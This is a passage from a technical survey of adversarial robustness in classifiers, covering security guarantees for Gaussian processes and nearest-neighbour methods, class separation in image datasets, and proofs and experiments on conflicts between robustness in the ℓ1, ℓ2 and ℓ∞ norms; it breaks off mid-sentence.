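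2. Suppose x′ lies outside every ball. Its similarity to training point i is then below τ, so write it as τ − κᵢ. If cᵢ is the sum of column i of K⁻¹, then p is at most the sum of (τ − κᵢ) · cᵢ over all training points.
3. Among all the inputs outside the balls, pick the x′ that makes this sum largest.
4. If p reaches τ there, the process labels an input outside the balls. If not, no other input outside the balls can reach τ either, and the process is still secure.
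5. Repeat the argument for the negative label with the input that makes the sum smallest. Far from the data every similarity falls to zero, and so does the output, so the largest value is never negative and the smallest is never positive.

Under step 4, a Gaussian process that learns may label inputs outside the balls, but the theorem does not imply that it must.

### Two training points on a line

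Consider an example with the kernel max(0, 1 − d/2), where d is the distance between two inputs on a line, and training points at 0 and 1.5. With τ = 0.7, the ball around each point has radius 0.6. The two points have a similarity of 0.25, so K is not the identity. If both points are labeled +1, each gets a weight of 0.8. If they are labeled −1 and +1, their weights are −1.33 and +1.33.

| Input x | Similarity to 0 | Similarity to 1.5 | Output, both labels +1 | Output, labels −1 and +1 |
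|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

The midpoint 0.75 lies outside both balls, but when both labels are +1, the process's output there is 0.8 × (0.625 + 0.625) = 1.0, well above the threshold. The process labels the whole gap between the balls. It also rejects x = −0.5, which is inside a ball, so learning has added some points to the labelled region and removed others.

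When the labels differ, the secure classifier leaves a gap of 0.3 between its two balls. The Gaussian process leaves a gap of 1.05, because it assigns the label −1 only up to 0.225 and the label +1 only from 1.275. Learning makes the attacker's job harder in this example, since an attacker who starts at 0 and wants the label +1 must travel 1.275 instead of 0.9. The process also labels some inputs outside the balls, such as 2.2, but they all lie on the far side of a training point from the other class.

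The last row also contradicts the inequality in step 2. At x = 2.2, the sum in that step is 0.52, but the real output with mixed labels is 0.87. The proof doesn't need the inequality, because steps 3 to 5 also work with the real output.

A bigger difficulty is that whether K is the identity matrix does not determine whether the process is secure. If the two points are a distance of 2 apart and both have the label +1, their similarity is 0 and K is the identity. But the midpoint has a similarity of 0.5 to each point and an output of 1.0, so the process still labels an input outside the balls.

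The reverse can happen too. With the kernel exp(−d) and opposite labels at a distance of 1.5, K is not the identity, but the process labels nothing outside the balls. Beyond each point, the size of the output exactly equals the similarity to that point, and between the points it is smaller. (This kernel never reaches zero, but the proof only needs it to fall towards zero.)

### A label outside the balls is not yet an error

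An adversarial example must be misclassified. In the example with two +1 points, the label at the midpoint is wrong only if a strip of the other class runs between them. If the midpoint also belongs to the +1 class, the process has generalised correctly. The theorem doesn't refer to the true labels outside the balls, so it holds in both cases. Grosse and colleagues' conclusion that generalisation enables evasion needs the further premise that some of the extra labels are wrong and close enough to a correctly labelled input for an attacker to reach.

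The static guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because its radius is measured from training points and an attacker usually starts from a new input. If a new input lies 0.5 from its nearest training point and the radius is 0.6, the guarantee covers only another 0.1 in the worst direction. An input more than 0.6 from every training point has no guaranteed label, and the secure classifier rejects it. These rejections can lower accuracy, as they did on Drebin.

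### Guarantees computed after learning

The defender can also train the classifier first and then calculate what it withstands. The three researchers who proved the theorem did this with Mauricio Álvarez in their work on vulnerability bounds. The 2023 journal version of that work describes the calculation in full.

For each feature, Smith and colleagues calculate an upper limit on how far the output can rise when that feature moves anywhere in its range, whatever the other features are. They add these limits, starting with the largest, until the total could carry an input from a confident label to the opposite confident label. The number of limits added is the guaranteed minimum number of features that must change to make that move. On a credit-approval task, for example, the move required a change in output of 2.13. The largest limit was 1.88 and the two largest totaled 3.68, so changing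 one feature can never be enough.

This holds for every confidently labelled input. The uncertain inputs between the two confidently labelled groups act as a buffer, much like the inputs the secure classifier rejects.

The next table gives the number of features an attacker must change at the most favourable settings. Each model had 100 training points.

| Task | Features | Gaussian process | Logistic regression |
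|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 or 5, shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels | 43 | at least 3 | at least 2 |
| Credit approval | 14 | at least 3 | at least 1 |
| Forged banknotes | 4 | at least 2 | at least 1 |
| Spam | 57 | at least 1 | at least 1 |

A guarantee of 1 is no protection. On the MNIST task, the Gaussian process was also more accurate than the other model, at over 80% compared with about 70%. Smith and colleagues concluded that their classifier "could be both accurate and provably robust". The spam result limits this claim, since both models were more than 85% accurate on that task but neither had any guarantee.

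Their credit experiments contain some evidence that learning and security conflict. With 400 training points condensed into two summary points, the classifier was 79% accurate and an attacker had to change at least two features. With ten summary points, accuracy rose to 82% but the guarantee fell to one feature. They tried five million pairs of inputs to check whether the calculation was too cautious, and found that changing one feature could be enough. But on a harder task, separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, the guarantee reached two pixels only with 128 summary points, the largest number they tried. A closer fit can therefore weaken or strengthen a guarantee, depending on the data.

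The method handles only two classes, and it covers only the ℓ0 norm because it counts changed features. Its bounds loosen as the number of training points grows, so larger tasks needed summary points. Cutting each feature's range into more slices tightens the bounds but takes longer. On the credit task, one slice gave a guarantee against changes to one feature in 49 seconds, while 100 slices gave a guarantee against changes to two features in 335 seconds for the same classifier.

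### Combining neighbours can create robustness

In the theorem, the security guarantee conflicts with learning when two training points influence the same input. Work on nearest-neighbour classifiers gives a reason to expect the opposite. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier assigns an input the majority label of its k closest training points, so with k = 1 it relies on a single stored label, as the secure classifier does. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017) studied how robust such classifiers are to ℓ2 changes as the training data grows without limit.

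If k stays fixed as the training set grows, robustness falls to zero wherever the labels are uncertain. Suppose one in ten inputs in some region has the minority label. With enough data, every neighbourhood, however small, contains a training point with that label, and when k = 1 the attacker only has to move the input next to it. When k = 3, the attacker needs a spot whose three nearest training points all have the minority label. Only about one spot in a thousand qualifies, but with enough data even a tiny neighbourhood contains thousands of separate spots to try. Accuracy can still be fairly high, and for k = 1 it approaches 82% in this region, where the best possible is 90%.

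If k instead grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), for n training points with d features, the classifier becomes as robust as the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the more probable label. Each prediction averages over many neighbours, and this shared influence makes the classifier robust by cancelling the noise in individual labels, provided the Bayes-optimal classifier is itself robust.

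Such a large k is rarely practical. For 2,000 MNIST images, the formula without its leading constant gives about 3,450 neighbours, more than the number of images. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed cleaning the training data and then using k = 1. Their method keeps a training point if a large group of neighbours confirms its label and every training point within a chosen radius has the same confirmed label. It then keeps as many other points as it can without leaving two points of different classes within that radius of each other. With their settings and 2,000 training points, the group contains about 157 neighbours, and at least 95% of them must agree.

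They tested the cleaned classifier against ordinary and adversarially trained nearest-neighbour classifiers, using attackers who knew the training data. The cleaned classifier had the highest accuracy at every attack size on a synthetic two-dimensional dataset and on a task of estimating the age of abalones. On MNIST 1s and 7s, it did slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones, perhaps because 2,000 images are few for 784 features. These results cover only particular attacks, but their direction is consistent with the theory.

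### How far apart the classes lie

A fixed radius r is harmless if every input is at least 2r from every input of another class, because balls of radius r around inputs of different classes then can't overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between classes in four image datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

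| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Half the distance exceeds the budget in every row. The margin is narrowest for SVHN, from which three duplicate or very noisy images were first removed. The SVHN test of CURE uses a budget of 12/255, about 0.047, which is already at the half-distance limit.

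They then proved that separated classes always allow a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust up to r. This classifier assigns x to the class whose nearest possible input is closest to x. An unmodified CIFAR-10 image is at distance 0 from its own class and, if the measured separation holds in general, at least 0.212 from the others. After a change of 0.1, it is at most 0.1 from its own class and at least 0.112 from the others, so its label stays the same. Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness are not inherently opposed, contrary to earlier suggestions that a trade-off might be inevitable.

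The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but building it requires knowing every possible image of each class, and a training set contains only some of them. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a new image can be far from all other classes and still be closer to an image of another class than to any of its own. The smallest distance in a sample may also be larger than the smallest distance among all possible images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that pairs close enough to matter must be rare, since they found none between their training and test images.

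The robust training methods the researchers tested, including adversarial training, did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap for two of the methods. The researchers attribute the shortfall in robustness to the training methods, not the data.

The distance between classes doesn't by itself predict how robust a trained model will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares altered versions of MNIST in which that distance is the same. Robust accuracy was 91.3% on a smoothed version, compared with 94.6% and 98.6% on two others.

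Robustness can also take more data to learn. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a flat boundary can separate with a margin of exactly r. For some such data, reducing the robust error to e takes a number of examples proportional to d/e, where d is the number of features, although an accurate classifier is easier to find. With 3,072 features and a target of 1%, d/e is about 300,000. If the margin is somewhat larger than r, the number of examples needed no longer has to grow with the number of features. This supports a milder version of the claim by Grosse and colleagues: a guarantee at the limit of what the data allow can greatly increase the number of examples needed, but it doesn't make learning impossible.

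### When the guaranteed region is too large

The best argument that fixed guarantees conflict with good classification is that they can cause a different kind of error, in which the classifier keeps the same label when it should change it. If a ball around an input contains inputs with a different true label, a classifier that gives the whole ball one label must misclassify some of the inputs in it.

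Suppose the true boundary between two classes is at 1, and a classifier guarantees the same label for every point within 0.5 of the input 0.7. The classifier then mislabels everything between 1 and 1.2. FGSM and PGD would not detect this error, because they search for a change in the predicted label, and a robust-accuracy test would count the input as a success. The classifier has become too invariant, and training it to withstand a larger perturbation budget makes the error worse.

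In the MNIST measurements, the balls around the two closest images of different classes overlap at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the largest step in the lengthscale experiment, so no classifier can give every point in each ball the label of the image at its centre. At 0.5, the guarantee is impossible for any two images of different classes. A uniform mid-grey image is within 0.5 of every image whose pixels lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee would require it to have every label. Real errors can begin at smaller budgets, since a perturbation may change the digit a person sees well before the balls meet.

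Calculating the guarantee after learning doesn't remove this risk. For example, Smith and colleagues proved a 76-pixel guarantee for 0s and 1s, but a person can draw a recognisable digit with 75 pixels. Some of the images the guarantee covers may therefore show a digit that has really changed. The proof limits only what the classifier does, so someone still has to check that its answer is right.

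### Letting the radius vary

A single radius for all inputs must be small enough for those closest to the other class, even if other inputs could safely have a larger one. Suppose class + has inputs at −6 and 0, and class − has one at 1. The balls around 0 and 1 overlap unless the radius is below 0.5, but the input at −6 could safely have a radius of 3.5. Any fixed radius above 0.5 forces an error near the boundary, so avoiding that error leaves the input at −6 with less protection than it could have.

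In *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) replace the fixed ball with a region that depends on the data. The region around an input contains every point closer to that input than to any input where the other label is at least as likely. In the example, the region around −6 extends to −2.5 and the region around 0 extends to 0.5.

The matching classifier gives each point where data can occur its Bayes-optimal label, and every other point the label of the nearest such point. It is as accurate as the Bayes-optimal classifier even when an attacker may move each input anywhere within its region. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also proved that no equally accurate classifier can have larger regions around every input. A classifier can enlarge some regions only by shrinking others.

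Ordinary learning methods can approach this ideal. For nearest neighbours, it is enough for k to grow faster than log n, and log n grows far more slowly than the √(dn log n) in the earlier result. For a million training points with ten features, log n is about 14 and √(dn log n) is about 11,750. Growth no faster than log n is not always enough. It provably fails when inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the probability of the positive label equals the input.

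Kernel classifiers, which weight every training label by its similarity to the new input, also converge if the similarity falls off fast enough with distance, as it does for the RBF kernel, and the lengthscale shrinks slowly enough as data accumulates. The result doesn't carry over directly to Gaussian processes, because kernel classifiers omit the K⁻¹ correction. But kernel classifiers do let many training points influence the same input, which the secure classifier does not allow. With a finite training set, the result gives no guarantee for any particular input.

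The regions also depend on the distance used to decide which input is closer. A region that is as large as possible in ℓ2 may allow only small changes in ℓ∞. For some data, robustness in one norm rules out robustness in another.

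## Why robustness in one norm can require weakness in another

Robustness in different norms can conflict even for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, so curvature can't be the basic cause. The distance from an input to that boundary has an exact formula in every norm, and the formula shows where the conflict comes from.

### Distance and the dual norm

A linear classifier's score at x is w·x + b, where w has one weight per feature, and the margin m is the absolute value of that score. To cross the boundary, an attacker needs to change x by some δ with |w·δ| ≥ m.

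Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can move the score:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm ℓq is the dual of ℓp. The norms ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. A successful change must therefore have an ℓp size of at least m/‖w‖_q. Some change always reaches this limit, so the limit is the exact distance:

ℓp distance to the boundary = m / ‖w‖_q

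An ℓ∞ attacker reaches the limit by moving every feature by the same amount in whichever direction reduces the margin, as FGSM does. An ℓ1 attacker puts the whole change on the feature with the largest weight, and an ℓ2 attacker moves along the weight vector w. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the formula for these three norms. The table applies it to classifiers with 100 features and a margin of 1.

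| Weights | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 equal to 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 25 equal to 0.2, the rest 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| One equal to 1, the rest 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three classifiers are equally robust in ℓ2. The classifier that spreads its weight over all 100 features is ten times as robust in ℓ1 as the single-weight classifier, but a tenth as robust in ℓ∞.

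The sum of the squared weights can never exceed the largest weight times the sum of all the weights, taken as absolute values. Putting this into the distance formula gives

(ℓ1 distance) × (ℓ∞ distance) ≤ (ℓ2 distance)²

All three classifiers in the table reach this ceiling. At the ceiling, a designer who keeps the ℓ2 distance fixed can gain robustness in one of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms only by losing it in the other.

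If the budgets were equal, robustness in ℓ∞ would also give robustness in ℓ1 and ℓ2, because the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls of the same radius. But researchers use very different budgets for the three norms. For CIFAR-10, *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (Patil, Tuttle and colleagues, 2021) used 0.031 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. This ℓ1 budget allows large changes to a few values, while the ℓ∞ budget allows small changes to all of them, so neither ball contains the other.

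### Matching the penalty to the attack

Designers often regularize a classifier by adding a penalty on the size of its weights to the training loss. The distance formula suggests measuring that size in the dual of the attacker's norm. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that, for support vector machines (SVMs), training with such a penalty is exactly equivalent to training against an adversary.

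An SVM is trained on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where the label y is −1 or +1. Suppose an adversary may shift the training points by amounts whose ℓp sizes add up to at most C. If no linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, the worst total loss the adversary can cause is

(hinge loss on the original points) + C · ‖w‖_q

The proof has two steps. First, shifting a point by δ raises its hinge loss by at most |w·δ|, so Hölder's inequality limits the total increase to C‖w‖_q. Second, the adversary can always achieve this increase. Any linear classifier gets at least one training point wrong, and pushing that point further in the wrong direction always raises its hinge loss, so using all of C on it adds the full C‖w‖_q.

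With C = 0.5, the classifier with 100 equal weights has a penalty of 5 against an ℓ∞ adversary but only 0.05 against an ℓ1 adversary. The single-weight classifier has a penalty of 0.5 against both. Training therefore favours the single weight when the adversary is ℓ∞ and equal weights when it is ℓ1.

The adversary in this theorem divides one perturbation budget among all the training points, whereas an evasion attacker can use a full budget on every input. If each training point has its own budget ε, its worst hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖_q). This loss still includes the dual norm, but points with a large enough margin no longer add to the penalty. Both results concern the loss on training points, so neither guarantees a radius within which a new input's classification stays the same.

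Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, using spam with 200 word features and PDF malware with 114 keyword counts. They assumed an attacker who knew the classifier and tried to change as few features as possible, which they modelled with the ℓ1 norm. Of the five penalties they compared, the one that matches this attack, ℓ∞, gave the classifier whose detection rate fell most slowly as the attacker changed more features.

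They also measured how evenly a classifier spreads its weights over its d features:

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d · ‖w‖_∞)

E is 1 when 100 weights are all equal and 0.01 when only one of them is nonzero. By the distance formula, d · E is also the ℓ1 distance divided by the ℓ∞ distance. So at a given ℓ2 distance, more even weights protect against sparse changes but tend to make the classifier easier to fool with dense ones. Demontis and colleagues tested ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but no ℓ∞ attack, so their experiments show the benefit of even weights but not this drawback.

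The malware test also shows the limits of describing an attacker by a norm. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF, but removing them may break the file. E does not account for this difference, and one classifier with a lower E than the standard SVM was more secure.

### Kernels and the choice of norm

An SVM can also draw curved boundaries by using a kernel, such as the RBF kernel in the lengthscale experiment, to map inputs into a much larger feature space and fitting a linear classifier there. Xu and colleagues showed that the usual penalty then protects against shifts in the feature space, measured by that space's version of the ℓ2 norm. With an RBF kernel, the training data are always separable in the feature space, so the penalty gives an upper limit on the worst loss rather than its exact value.

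For an RBF kernel with lengthscale l, changing an input by an ℓ2 length of s moves its point in the feature space by

√(2 − 2·exp(−s²/2l²))

which is never more than s/l. This movement depends only on the ℓ2 length. The kernel therefore treats noise of 0.1 on every pixel of an MNIST image, with its length of 2.8, as a larger change than switching one pixel from black to white, with a length of 1. A longer lengthscale shrinks both movements but can't reverse their order. For that, the designer needs a kernel that measures distance differently.

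This fits *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (2016), in which Russu, Demontis and colleagues reported that the choice of kernel was crucial to the security of spam and PDF malware detectors. Adjusting the kernel's parameters and penalising the two kinds of error unequally improved security further by making the classifier enclose the legitimate data more tightly.

### Two attacks that no classifier can withstand together

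The linear examples leave open whether a more flexible classifier could be robust in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for one artificial distribution, no classifier can be robust in both norms.

In this distribution, the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. All the features are independent given the label.

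With d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.977, η is 0.02. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 50.8% of the time, but the sign of the weak features' sum is correct 97.7% of the time, as often as the strong feature. The table shows how large a change is needed to make each kind of feature point to the opposite label.

| Features to reverse | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
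| The strong feature, from y to −y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All the weak features, by 2η each | 0.04 | 4 | 400 |

The strong feature is much harder to reverse than the weak features in ℓ∞, but much easier in ℓ1. Adding more weak features widens both gaps, although the ℓ2 size stays at 2α. The next table gives the accuracy of two simple classifiers against an attacker with a budget of 0.04 in ℓ∞ or 2 in ℓ1.

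| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Each classifier withstands one attack and fails almost completely under the other. By the theorem, the error rates under the two attacks average at least one half for every classifier. A classifier that always outputs +1 does equally well, with an error rate of one half under each attack.

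The proof uses two fixed attacks:

1. The ℓ∞ attack subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which changes their mean from yη to −yη. An input labelled +1 then has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1.
2. The ℓ1 attack replaces x₀ with −x₀. An input labelled −1 then also has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1.
3. The two groups of attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. If it labels a share a of them +1, it is right on a share a of the first group and 1 − a of the second.
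4. The same argument applies with the labels swapped. If the classifier gives +1 to a share b of inputs with a strong feature typical of −1 and weak features typical of +1, it is right on 1 − b of those from the ℓ∞ attack and b of those from the ℓ1 attack.
5. Accuracy is therefore ½(1 + a − b) under the ℓ∞ attack and ½(1 − a + b) under the ℓ1 attack. These always add up to 1.

A stronger attack within the same budgets can only lower accuracy further, so the average error is at least one half. Union accuracy, the share of inputs that withstand every listed attack, is at most one half.

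The theorem holds for this distribution and these budgets, not for all data. Its definition of error also treats the original label as correct after the attack, which is debatable here. In the example, the strong feature gives odds of about 40 to 1 in favour of the original label, while the weak features after the ℓ∞ attack typically give odds of about 3,000 to 1 against it. An ideal classifier that didn't know about the attack would therefore switch labels, which is an error under the theorem's definition.

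Faint noise on a photograph, by contrast, doesn't change what a person sees. The theorem is relevant to images only if trained networks rely on patterns that resemble the weak features. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that networks do, but caution that results for such simple distributions don't necessarily mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

They proved a similar result for ℓ∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts, which they model as moving the strong feature to one of several positions. With at least 200 weak features and 49 possible positions, one classifier has an error rate below 10% against the noise, and another has an error rate below 10% against the movements. They estimate that any single classifier's error rate must average at least about 42.5% across the two.

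Because the main theorem covers every classifier, no choice of boundary curvature can avoid the conflict on this distribution at these budgets.

### The best boundary for each norm

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives an earlier argument for a conflict between norms. In its example, two classes lie on two spheres with the same centre, say with radii 1 and 3. The best boundary in ℓ2 is the sphere of radius 2, which is 1 away from every input.

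For ℓ∞, they take the boundary made up of all points equally far from the two classes in that norm. One such point lies above the top of the inner sphere. An ℓ∞ ball is a cube, so rest a cube on the top of the inner sphere and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. If there are n features and the cube has half-width Δ, then

(n − 1)Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 9

The centre of the cube lies on the ℓ∞ boundary, at an ℓ2 distance of only Δ from the inner sphere. Δ is 0.93 with 2 features, 0.26 with 100 and 0.05 with 3,072. The ℓ∞ boundary is therefore much closer to the inner class in ℓ2 than the sphere of radius 2 is, and this difference grows with the number of features. In experiments, networks trained with an ℓ∞-robust loss also became less robust in ℓ2 as the number of features grew.

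Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concluded that, in general, no single boundary is the most robust in every norm. They therefore argued that a network trained against ℓ∞ changes has learned the boundary it was trained to learn, and that failing against ℓ2 changes does not mean it has "overfitted". They expect the most robust boundary to differ between norms whenever the classes are curved.

Their example doesn't fully support this conclusion, because the sphere of radius 2 is also the best boundary in ℓ∞. They measure robustness by the smallest distance from any input to the boundary. Reaching the sphere of radius 2 takes an ℓ2 change of at least 1, and so an ℓ∞ change of at least 1/√n. No boundary can do better, because the two classes are only 2/√n apart in ℓ∞ along the diagonal. A defender can therefore choose this sphere for ℓ∞ robustness and lose nothing in ℓ2. The experiments suggest that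 training may not find that boundary, but they don't show that a conflict is unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh's proof covers every possible boundary, so it does show that a conflict is unavoidable for their distribution.

### What curvature adds

As in the quadratic bound, a change δ affects a curved loss through a linear part, g·δ, and a quadratic part, ½δᵀHδ. If δ has ℓp norm at most ε, the linear part is at most ε‖g‖_q, as for a linear classifier. Flattening the loss reduces the quadratic part but doesn't change the linear part, so it can't remove the conflict between norms that already exists for a flat boundary.

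The quadratic part depends on the norm too. Suppose the loss bends in only one direction, u, which has an ℓ2 length of 1, and let ν be its second derivative in that direction. The quadratic part is then ½ν(u·δ)², and Hölder's inequality limits it to

½νε²‖u‖_q²

The next table gives the largest quadratic part for ν = 1, using the three CIFAR-10 budgets of Patil and colleagues.

| Direction in which the loss bends | ℓ∞, ε = 0.031 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ1, ε = 12 |
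|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 3,072 values | 1.48 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| A single value | 0.0005 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The last entry is only 0.5 because a pixel value can't change by more than 1. The ℓ2 attacker gains the same amount from both kinds of curvature. The ℓ∞ attacker gains far more from spread-out curvature, and the ℓ1 attacker gains more from curvature in a single value.

A designer who penalises curvature in only some directions, as CURE does, therefore favours some norms over others. Lowering the largest eigenvalue of H, ν, is more general because it lowers the bound on the quadratic part in all three norms. That bound is ½νε² in ℓ1 and ℓ2 and ½νdε² in ℓ∞, where d is the number of features.

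Boundary curvature can also make the relation between norms vary between inputs. For a linear classifier, the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 distances to the boundary have the same ratio at every input, so Göpfert and colleagues point out that measuring robustness in a different norm only rescales the budget. They show that this does not hold for a boundary shaped like the parabola x₂ = x₁². The next table compares two inputs below the parabola, both at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from it.

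| Input | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1), below the lowest point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1.21, −0.46), beside the 45° slope | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |

These two inputs are equally robust in ℓ2, but an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.8 can push only the second across the boundary, while one with an ℓ1 budget of 1.2 can push only the first. We can therefore infer less from robustness in one norm about which inputs are safe in another when the boundary is curved than when it is flat.

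### Do the attacks point the same way?

Patil and colleagues proposed that ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations to the same image have very different directions if the boundary nearby is strongly curved, and similar directions if it is nearly flat. If they are right, a defence that pushes a nearly flat boundary away in those shared directions could help against all three.

They compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained normally and the other trained on ℓ∞ perturbations with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. For each network, they computed all three kinds of perturbation for every image. They then used the ℓ2 perturbations to define a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of those perturbations each direction accounts for, and measured how strongly all three kinds lined up with each direction.

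In the normally trained network, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations spread over almost all of the roughly 3,000 directions. In the adversarially trained network, all three kinds were concentrated in the first 250 directions, beyond which the average squared alignment fell below 10% of its maximum.

Patil and colleagues attribute the change to a flatter boundary, but they measured only the alignment and relied on earlier work for the drop in curvature. Paiton and colleagues later measured such a drop directly in a different network. Even so, comparing two networks can't show that flatness caused the alignment.

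A flat decision boundary alone doesn't guarantee that the best attacks in different norms align. For the linear classifier with 100 equal weights, the best ℓ∞ attack moves every feature equally, while the best ℓ1 attack moves only one. The cosine between these two directions is 0.1, so they are nearly perpendicular. Alignment also doesn't make a network robust in all three norms, as the low union accuracy of networks trained only on ℓ∞ attacks shows.

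### Mixed attacks and the norms in between

Flatness has a clearer benefit against an attacker who combines two kinds of change. Suppose the attacker may use a fraction β of the budget in one norm and 1 − β of the budget in another. Tramèr and Boneh proved that if a linear classifier withstands each attack at its full budget, it also withstands every such mixture.

For the classifier with 25 weights of 0.2 and a margin of 1, a budget of 0.18 in ℓ∞ can move the score by 0.9, and so can a budget of 4.5 in ℓ1. Combining half of each budget can also move it by 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, which is not enough to cross the boundary. In general, the effect of a mixture is a weighted average of the two separate effects, so it can't exceed the larger one.

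The proof extends to a classifier that is linear only near the input, provided the linear region also covers the mixtures, which can lie outside both original balls. In the example, the half-and-half attack moves one feature by 2.34 and the other 99 by 0.09 each, which exceeds both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 budgets. The networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained on CIFAR-10 behaved much like the linear case, since mixtures of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ changes did no more damage than using the more effective of the two on each image.

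A nonlinear classifier can withstand both attacks and still fail against their mixtures. Tramèr and Boneh return to their distribution of strong and weak features, with α = 2, p₀ = 0.977 and at least 200 weak features. They lower the ℓ∞ budget from 2η to 1.5η and raise the ℓ1 budget from 2 to 3. The classifier

sign( 3·sign(x₀) + (2/√d)·(x₁ + … + x_d) )

then keeps a union accuracy of at least 65%. Because it uses only the sign of x₀, an ℓ1 attacker who has reversed that feature gains nothing by pushing it further. The attacker has to spend the rest of the budget on the weak features, where it achieves little.

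No classifier, including this one, can be right more than half the time against an attack that combines two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget with one third of the ℓ1 budget. The ℓ1 part sets the strong feature to 0, and the ℓ∞ part shifts the mean of every weak feature to 0, so the altered input contains no information about its label.

Therefore, no linear classifier could have reached 65% against the two separate attacks, because it would then have withstood the mixtures too. Only a nonlinear classifier can resist both attacks at these budgets on this distribution, so requiring a linear classifier would reduce security.

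Mixtures also help explain what guarantees in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ imply for the norms in between. Croce and Hein studied how the two guarantees together yield one for every norm between them. The ℓ2 case follows from the earlier inequality for linear classifiers. If the ℓ1 distance is at least ε₁ and the ℓ∞ distance is at least ε∞, the ℓ2 distance is at least

√(ε₁ · ε∞)

For the CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 and 0.031, this gives 0.61, more than the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that researchers test separately. A classifier that is linear throughout the region the mixtures cover would therefore pass the ℓ2 test automatically.

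If the classifier may bend within that region, the guarantee is weaker. It then covers only the ℓ2 changes that fit within at least one of the two original budgets. The shortest change that reaches the limit of both moves one of the d values by ε∞ and spreads the rest of ε₁ evenly over the others, which gives an ℓ2 length of

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1))

For CIFAR-10, this is about 0.22. The ℓ∞ guarantee alone ensures an ℓ2 distance of only 0.031, because an attacker could put the whole change on a single input value.

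## Experiments in which a defence in one norm left another norm open

The proofs of a conflict between norms concern linear classifiers and artificial data, so they don't show how strongly it affects trained networks. To find out, researchers train a network against attacks in one norm and then attack it in another. Robust accuracy usually drops, but the drop alone doesn't show which of three things happened. The training may have left the network as easy to fool in the second norm as an ordinary one, or made it easier to fool. It may also have caused gradient masking, so that the network only looks robust in the second norm. Distinguishing these cases requires an undefended network for comparison and at least one gradient-free attack, and many experiments lack one or the other.

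### Attacks on an ℓ∞-trained MNIST network

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST against PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks in their tests. They then invited others to attack it without changing any pixel by more than 0.3.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that rule. They used an attack called EAD, which minimises

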